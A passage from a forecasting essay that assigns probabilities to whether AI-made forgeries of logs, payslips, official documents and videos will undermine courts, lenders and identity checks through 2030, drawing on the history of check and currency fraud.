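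England last changed this rule within three years of the Law Commission's recommendation, and the Horizon scandal gives ministers a strong reason to change it again. But 20 months after the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence closed, the presumption still stands, and the committee that writes court rules worries that parties would have to prove that every computer worked. A government bill would raise the estimate to about 80%, and an announcement that court rules are enough would lower it to 15%.

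Courts and insurers will probably still accept logs exported by an interested party in 2030, because most are genuine and opponents seldom challenge them. In disputed cases, they will probably rely instead on a copy from a phone company, a vehicle manufacturer or another holder with no stake in the outcome. Signing data at the sensor, as nuclear-test monitors do, will probably stay limited to a few expensive systems. A published ruling that a log was fabricated could speed up the move away from exported logs more than any drop in the price of AI generators, since writing false entries has always been nearly free. A cheap AI agent that could make a log agree with records the forger already had would be a better reason to raise the rate above 10%.

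### Official documents

| Statement | Check at end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sumsub reports that AI-made documents were more than 10% of the fakes it caught in 2028 | 2028 | 70% |
| At least three of Australia's four largest home lenders refuse customers' own copies as proof of a salary and get the data from a bank, employer or tax office | 2028 | 25% |
| The same statement | 2030 | 60% |
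| The US rule that admits sealed public documents without further proof is still in force | 2030 | 95% |

Sumsub's share was 2% for 2025 and perhaps 4% in the second half of that year. To reach 10%, it has to grow about two and a half times from the second-half level in three years. The rival vendor Shufti projected a sixfold rise in deepfake identity fraud in 2026 alone. Vendors have an incentive to predict steep growth, but this forecast requires much less than Shufti projected. The biggest risk to the forecast is that Sumsub changes its definition or stops publishing the figure.

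Experience with checks suggests that lenders will stop accepting copies of payslips about ten years after forgery became easy. Photographs of payslips became easy to fake convincingly between 2023 and 2025, which points to the early 2030s. The industry could move sooner, since two large Australian mortgage groups already want brokers to use direct data and Commonwealth Bank's suspect loans have embarrassed lenders. But the incentive is weaker than it was with checks, because a forged check costs the bank its full value at once, while a borrower with a false payslip may make every payment. Lenders could also refuse copies in most cases but make exceptions for people paid in cash, which would make the forecast wrong.

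A sharp fall in house prices would change this estimate most, because lenders would learn from defaults how much the false documents had cost them. If a regulator demanded direct data, the 2028 figure would rise to perhaps 70%. Cheaper generators would make little difference, since convincing copies are already cheap.

A seal will almost certainly keep its legal effect, even after bank clerks stop giving any weight to a scanned one, because changing a federal rule takes years and the committee has not proposed repealing the exemption for sealed documents. The committee's draft deepfake rule would still let an opponent challenge such a document with evidence of forgery.

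### If institutions adapt with little loss

Others, however, expect institutions to adjust. The law professors Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky expect courts to manage with small changes, and Gavin Wilde wants people to rely on institutions, as they did during earlier waves of fakery. Harris gives the philosophical argument in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. He compares viewers with a man locked in a room full of televisions, who cannot tell from the screens alone whether they show the outside world. Even videos that agree with each other would not help him, because one forger could have made them all. Unlike this man, real viewers can ask who supplied the footage.

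The history of money supports this forecast. Copiers and printers spread to almost every office and home, yet counterfeit dollars became rarer, and banks kept check losses flat while attempted check fraud rose by more than a quarter in two years. Judson also cites theoretical models of why this can happen. Counterfeiting in these models settles at either a very low or a very high level, depending on how expensive notes are to fake and how easy they are to check. Most forgers in these models give up if checking takes almost no effort.

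That theory suggests where the opposing forecast should hold. A lender can query a bank or a tax office for a small fee, and a newsroom can search a satellite catalog for free, so forgery of those records should stay near the low level once the checks are routine. A bystander's video has no issuer and takes a reporter time to check, so forgery of such videos could settle at the high level. The same is true of many of the papers and recordings that asylum offices and family courts see.

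Adapting also takes money and causes inconvenience, which "little loss" tends to leave out. In 2003 one in five of the largest US banks spent more than $20 million on fighting check fraud, not counting losses from the fraud itself. In 1996 the Federal Reserve proposed letting banks hold local checks for three business days instead of two, to give them more time to spot bad ones. Consumer groups objected that honest customers would suffer, and the two-day limit stayed, according to *Retail Payments Issues*, a US government report. Check fraud has also persisted. Checks and debit cards ranked highest for fraud attempts in a Federal Reserve survey from April 2026, according to the *Federal Reserve Report* (2026) from OrboGraph, which sells check-fraud software.

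Harris warns that the problem, though solvable, may not be solved consistently, because people can distrust good sources and trust bad ones. The outcomes of two forecasts will help show how far institutions adapt.

| Statement | Check at end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None of the ten largest banks in the United States, Britain or Australia has reported a loss of more than $1 billion that it attributes mainly to AI-made documents | 2030 | 92% |
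| A court in one of those countries has quashed a criminal conviction because AI-made evidence helped to secure it | 2030 | 30% |

Large banks are likely to meet the first test because their own money is at risk, they can check documents with issuers, and property secures most of their biggest loans. Commonwealth Bank's A$1 billion in suspect home loans shows that a bank can be exposed on that scale, but suspect loans are not the same as losses, and most of the known false documents were made without AI.

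The second test is harder for the opposing forecast, because an innocent defendant suffers for the court's mistake. In Texas, false audiovisual evidence led to an indictment before prosecutors dropped the case. The probability is only 30% because wrongful convictions take a long time to come to light, and some of the Horizon convictions stood for more than 20 years. If no court has quashed a conviction over AI-made evidence by the end of 2030, that will be only weak evidence that no such conviction was wrong.
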